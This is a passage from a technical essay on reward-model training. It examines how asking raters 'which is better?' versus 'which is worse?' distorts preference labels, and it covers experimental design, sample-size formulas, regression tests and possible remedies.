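Suppose 69% of choosers pick an enriched response as better and 69% of rejecters pick it as worse, as in the earlier compatibility example. A reward model trained only on the "better" labels would score the enriched response 0.8 higher than the other response, and one trained only on the flipped "worse" labels would score it 0.8 lower. With an even mix, the enriched response is preferred in 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 31% = 50% of the labels, so the score gap is zero. With 80% "better" labels, it is preferred in 61.4% of the labels and scores about 0.46 higher.

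The table compares this with accentuation (a multiplier of 1.5) and noisy rejection (one in ten answers reversed). Each entry is the fitted score gap in favour of response A.

| Explanation | Picked as better / worse | Only "better" labels | 80% "better" | Even mix | Only "worse" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 69% / 69% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| Accentuation | 82% / 27% | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
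| Noisy rejection | 82% / 25% | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

The mix of questions can change the winner only when the two questions produce different winners. In the election example, 60% picked the detailed response as better and 55% picked it as worse. It wins the pooled data only if more than a third of the labels come from the "better" question. A developer who cut the share of "better" labels from 40% to 30% would reverse the majority without anyone changing their mind, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not remove this effect.

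A real reward model learns from all the pairs together which features tend to win, then uses those features to score responses that nobody has labelled. Suppose people choosing the better response weigh strengths at 1.2 and weaknesses at 0.8, and people rejecting the worse one do the reverse. A model trained on an even mix of their labels will weigh strengths and weaknesses about equally. With 80% "better" labels, the weights will be roughly 1.12 and 0.88, so new responses with marked strengths and weaknesses will also score higher than they would under an even mix.

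### Why smaller gaps matter

Under accentuation or noise, the pooled labels still favour the right response in each pair, so a test that only counts correct picks could miss the problem. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) adjusted a reward model's scores to fit how each of 1,394 people used a 0–100 rating scale. The adjustment reduced the error in predicting their ratings by 8.58%, but the model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly, the same as before. Raj proves that the ranking accuracy could not change, because the adjustment multiplies scores by a positive number and adds a constant, which keeps them in the same order.

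Training an assistant, however, depends on the size of the gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains an assistant slowly if it barely separates the responses the assistant is likely to give. Their lower bound on training time rises as the variance of the scores falls, scaling with the variance to the power −1/3. Shrinking every gap by a third leaves 4/9 of the variance, which raises the bound by about 31%. Developers often rescale rewards before training, though, which would undo a uniform shrinkage.

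Uneven shrinkage is harder to undo. Suppose raters answer "which is better?" about cookery and "which is worse?" about medicine, and accentuation turns equally large differences in quality into gaps of 1.5 and 1.0. Training usually balances high scores against a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the assistant's starting behaviour. The best balance multiplies the starting odds of giving the better response by

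e^(gap / λ)

If the two responses start out equally likely and λ is 0.5, the assistant ends up giving the better cookery response 95% of the time and the better medical response 88% of the time. It gives the worse response more than twice as often on medicine only because raters answered a different question about the medical responses.

Shrinkage can change the order of responses that raters never compare directly. Suppose A is better than B by 1 point and C is better than B by 1.2, so C is the best. Raters compare A with B under the "better" question, where accentuation increases A's lead to 1.5. They compare C with B under the "worse" question, where C's lead stays at 1.2. The reward model then ranks A above C. Using the same mix of questions for every comparison on a prompt avoids this.

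Noise distorts score gaps differently from accentuation. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an unreliable annotator either as someone who sometimes answers at random or as someone whose answers all depend less on the score gap. Researchers usually model the second kind by dividing every gap by a "temperature". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that if people label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%.

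Accentuation shrinks all gaps by the same proportion, as a temperature does, while occasional backwards answers shrink large gaps most. If one rejecter in ten answers backwards, no response can win more than 90% of the flipped labels. A true gap of 1 then becomes 0.78, and a true gap of 4 becomes 2.05. A correction designed for one distortion will therefore not quite fix the other.

### Designing a test

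A suitable test shows many raters the same pairs of responses and, for each rater and pair, randomly asks either "which is better?" or "which is worse?". No rater should answer both questions about the same pair, because Downs and Shafir's students apparently made their answers consistent when they could see both. Many of Chen's participants who were asked to reject an option misread their instructions, even though they answered only one kind of question. Grouping questions with the same wording into blocks, and clearly marking each change, should reduce such mistakes.

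Raters should be asked both questions over the same period, since their standards can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models. It kept only votes on models that had not changed, and found that visitors increasingly called both answers bad. Votes for one answer over the other were more stable, and the stronger model's share showed no trend during 2024. Even so, a developer who collected "better" labels one year and "worse" labels the next could not be sure that the question had caused any difference between them.

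Each response should appear first half the time under each question. Researchers who use LLM judges often ask in both orders. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this and picks a winner at random when the two verdicts conflict. A random pick is reasonable for selecting an answer, but a test should keep the conflicting verdicts because they show whether position matters more under one question than the other.

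Some raters should also answer an identical question again later. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) shows why repeats alone are not enough. Seven language models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, running each of twelve versions of the task three times. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between runs of the same version but 0.76 between versions. None of the versions reversed the question, but a judge's answers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?" could likewise each be stable across repeats and still not match each other.

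Asking raters the same question twice helps to show whether rejecting is noisier than choosing. If a rater has a stable preference but answers backwards one time in ten, their two answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. But a rater who always overlooks the word "worse" will give consistent, reversed answers, so the test also needs a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct response and gibberish. Repeating questions costs money, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeats can be informative. Researchers should decide in advance whom to exclude for inconsistency, because exclusions can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

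Before the test, a separate group should rate the strengths and weaknesses of every response. The researcher can then select pairs in which the enriched response is better overall and pairs in which it is worse, as Ganzach recommends for separating compatibility from accentuation. Pairs that are equally enriched but differ in quality are a further check. Pairs of poor responses test whether rejecting is easier when both options are bad. Raters should have to pick one response each time, since ties would distort the choose-plus-reject sum.

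### Estimating the mismatch

For each pair, the researcher names a focal response in advance, usually the enriched one. The estimate is the focal response's choose-plus-reject sum minus 1:

D = C + R − 1

If n₁ people answer the "better" question and n₂ answer the "worse" question, its standard error is

√(C(1 − C)/n₁ + R(1 − R)/n₂)

With equal groups, the number of judgements per question needed for an 80% chance of detecting a mismatch at the 5% significance level is

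n ≈ 7.85 × (C(1 − C) + R(1 − R)) / D²

When both shares are near 50%, detecting a 5-point departure of their sum from 100% takes about 1,570 judgements per question. A 10-point departure takes about 390, and a 19-point departure, like the one in Shafir's custody problem, takes about 110.

Detecting a mismatch takes many more judgements than showing which response people prefer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 2.63 / δ² judgements for a 90% chance of showing a preference, where δ is the distance of the response's win rate from 50%. If a response wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the test takes about 730 judgements. Detecting a 6-point mismatch with the same chance of success takes about 2,900 in total, four times as many, because the researcher must estimate two shares from half the judgements each.

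These figures assume independent judgements. If each rater makes m judgements with a correlation of ρ between them, and answers only one kind of question, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 1,570 becomes about 3,060. The increase is smaller if each rater answers both kinds of question, on different pairs, because a rater's general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, then affect both sides of the comparison, and only differences in how raters react to the question remain. Judgements of the same pair are also related, so it is better to ask both questions about every pair for the same reason. For an LLM judge, asking about one pair 1,570 times would measure the mismatch on that pair precisely but reveal little about others, so it is better to add pairs than repeats.

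Using the same answers to pick the focal response can create a mismatch where none exists. Suppose nobody has a preference, ten people answer each question, and the researcher makes whichever response more choosers picked the focal one. By luck, that response will get about 62% of the choices on average but only 50% of the rejections, which add up to 112%. Using the earlier ratings to pick the focal response avoids this.

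Comparing two kinds of pair takes even more data. To detect a 10-point difference between the sum for pairs where the enriched response is better overall and the sum for pairs where it is worse, a researcher needs about 785 judgements per question for each kind of pair, or 3,140 in all.

### Separating the explanations

A regression can use all the pairs at once. After flipping the "worse" answers, the researcher records whether each answer favours response A and sets q to 0 for the "better" question and 1 for the "worse" question. S is A's lead in strengths and W is its excess of weaknesses, both taken from the earlier ratings. The model is

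log-odds of favouring A = (a + c × q) × S − (b + d × q) × W + position, rater and pair terms

This is the earlier weighting model with the change between questions written out. When people choose and reject, strengths have weights a and a + c, respectively, and weaknesses have weights b and b + d. The position term should also be free to differ between the questions, in case raters tend to pick the first response only when asked for the worse one. The table gives the predicted changes, using the earlier weights for compatibility and a drop from 1.5 to 1 for accentuation.

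| Explanation | c (change in weight of strengths) | d (change in weight of weaknesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Accentuation | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Noisy rejection | negative | negative |
| Ganzach's commitment account | about 0 | negative |

Compatibility and accentuation both predict a negative c, so the coefficient on weaknesses, d, is needed to tell them apart. If both processes operate, d may be close to zero even though the question affects the judgments. The researcher should then use d − c to measure compatibility and c + d to measure accentuation or noise, provided S and W are in units that count equally overall. This works only if strengths and weaknesses vary separately across the pairs, so a set in which every response with more strengths also has more weaknesses would be of little use.

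Error rates on obvious pairs can be used to distinguish accentuation from noise, which can't be done from the coefficients alone. Accentuation should produce almost no mistakes when the choice is between a correct answer and gibberish, while careless reading produces mistakes however large the difference between the responses is.

The effect of the question may also vary between raters or judges. Reiter and colleagues used a regression that gave each tweet its own baseline and let the effect of each design choice differ by model. Showing tweets in batches of six made three models apply the hate-speech label more often and four apply it less often, which an average across models would have hidden. The share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful varied across designs with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points for the models, compared with roughly 3 for human raters across similar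 designs. A test on people would therefore be a poor guide to how an LLM judge responds to being asked which response is "worse".

### What a developer can do

One remedy that adds no labeling cost is to ask the same question in every comparison. The scores then don't depend on the mix of questions, but any bias in the question itself remains. If the compatibility hypothesis is right, "better" labels give extra weight to strengths and "worse" labels to weaknesses, and a developer with only one kind of label cannot tell how much. Anthropic's harm labels all came from asking which response was more harmful, so pooling them with answers to "which is less harmful?" could make the scores depend on the mix again. It may make sense to match the question to the use, asking "which is worse?" for a filter that discards responses and "which is better?" for an assistant that has to give one.

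Another option is to ask both questions equally often and average the answers. Best-worst scaling does something similar when it subtracts an item's "worst" picks from its "best" picks. The two questions have to be balanced within each topic, and preferably within each pair. Averaging then cancels opposite tilts towards strengths and weaknesses, although people might not want equal weighting on reflection. It also wastes some effort if accentuation is right, because with a multiplier of 1.5 it takes 2.25 times as many "worse" labels as "better" labels to detect a small lead. And unless the developer stores the question with each label, a gap of zero could mean either that people have no preference or that the majorities on the two questions favor different responses.

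A developer who does store the question can fit a separate scale for each:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here the scale s is 1 for "better" labels, and training estimates it for "worse" labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that the standard Bradley-Terry model fixes this scale at 1 for everyone. If accentuation multiplies differences by 1.5 when people choose, the estimate for "worse" labels should be about 0.67, and the reward model recovers the full gaps from both kinds of label.

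Nobody appears to have fitted a scale for each question direction, but several researchers have fitted scales for raters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets the scale depend on each rater's characteristics, using 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The estimated scale was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, which means their picks matched the model's scores more closely. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) fits a scale for each LLM judge, and *Labels have Human Values* (2026) fits one for each group of values that labels may reflect.

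The nearest precedent for a separate scale for each question comes from robotics. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied several types of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons. They estimated how closely people's feedback followed a known reward function, then used the estimate to learn an unknown one. A developer could calibrate the "better" and "worse" questions the same way, using pairs of responses whose difference in quality is known.

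Fitting a scale makes training harder. The scale multiplies the score gap, so doubling every scale and halving every gap would fit the labels equally well. Fixing the "better" scale at 1 removes this ambiguity, but only if raters answer both questions about some of the same kinds of pair. If medical pairs have only "worse" labels, small gaps there could come from either the question or similar responses. The best fit is also harder to find, so Liu, Lu and Sun had to alternate between updating the scores and updating the scales. Allowing for uncertainty in the scale also widens the confidence intervals around the scores.

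No positive scale can correct a change in the winner. In the 69% and 69% example, the "worse" labels would need a scale of −1, which would also reverse all the pairs on which the two questions agree. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar limit with simulated raters who preferred a biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. With every fixed scale tried, from 0.1 to 1, the trained model gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time on the larger test. Accuracy rose to 67.6% when the researchers reduced the weight of individual comparisons that a language model judged likely to reflect bias. Their questions had correct answers, but when people weigh detail against errors differently under two questions, it's unclear which weighting is biased.

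Raters can instead score accuracy, detail and other attributes separately, without picking an overall winner. The developer then decides openly how much each attribute should count. Such ratings may be less sensitive to whether raters are asked to choose or reject, since choosers and rejecters in the study by Chandrashekar and colleagues rated the enriched options almost identically. But ratings require more work from each rater and often result in ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model's separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, whereas direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Raters also use scales differently. The method in *AGORA* (2026) estimates how strict and how reliable each LLM judge is on each attribute, which helps to make their ratings comparable, but it does not determine how much detail should compensate for an error.

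A "both are bad" option shows the developer whether the winning response is any good, which neither question does. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) uses these votes by adding an imaginary bad model with a score of zero, which gives real models' scores a fixed reference point. However, the option reduces the number of direct preferences collected. Ties and "both bad" votes made up 27.5% to 38.0% of the comparison records in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which excluded them from its main experiments.

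The meaning of "both bad" also changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that its share of votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole sample, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Estimating each month's strictness from votes on other unchanged models removed most of this drift, reducing the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same by having raters keep judging a fixed set of old responses. That would keep "bad" comparable from month to month, but the remaining votes would still depend on whether raters were looking for the better response or the worse one.
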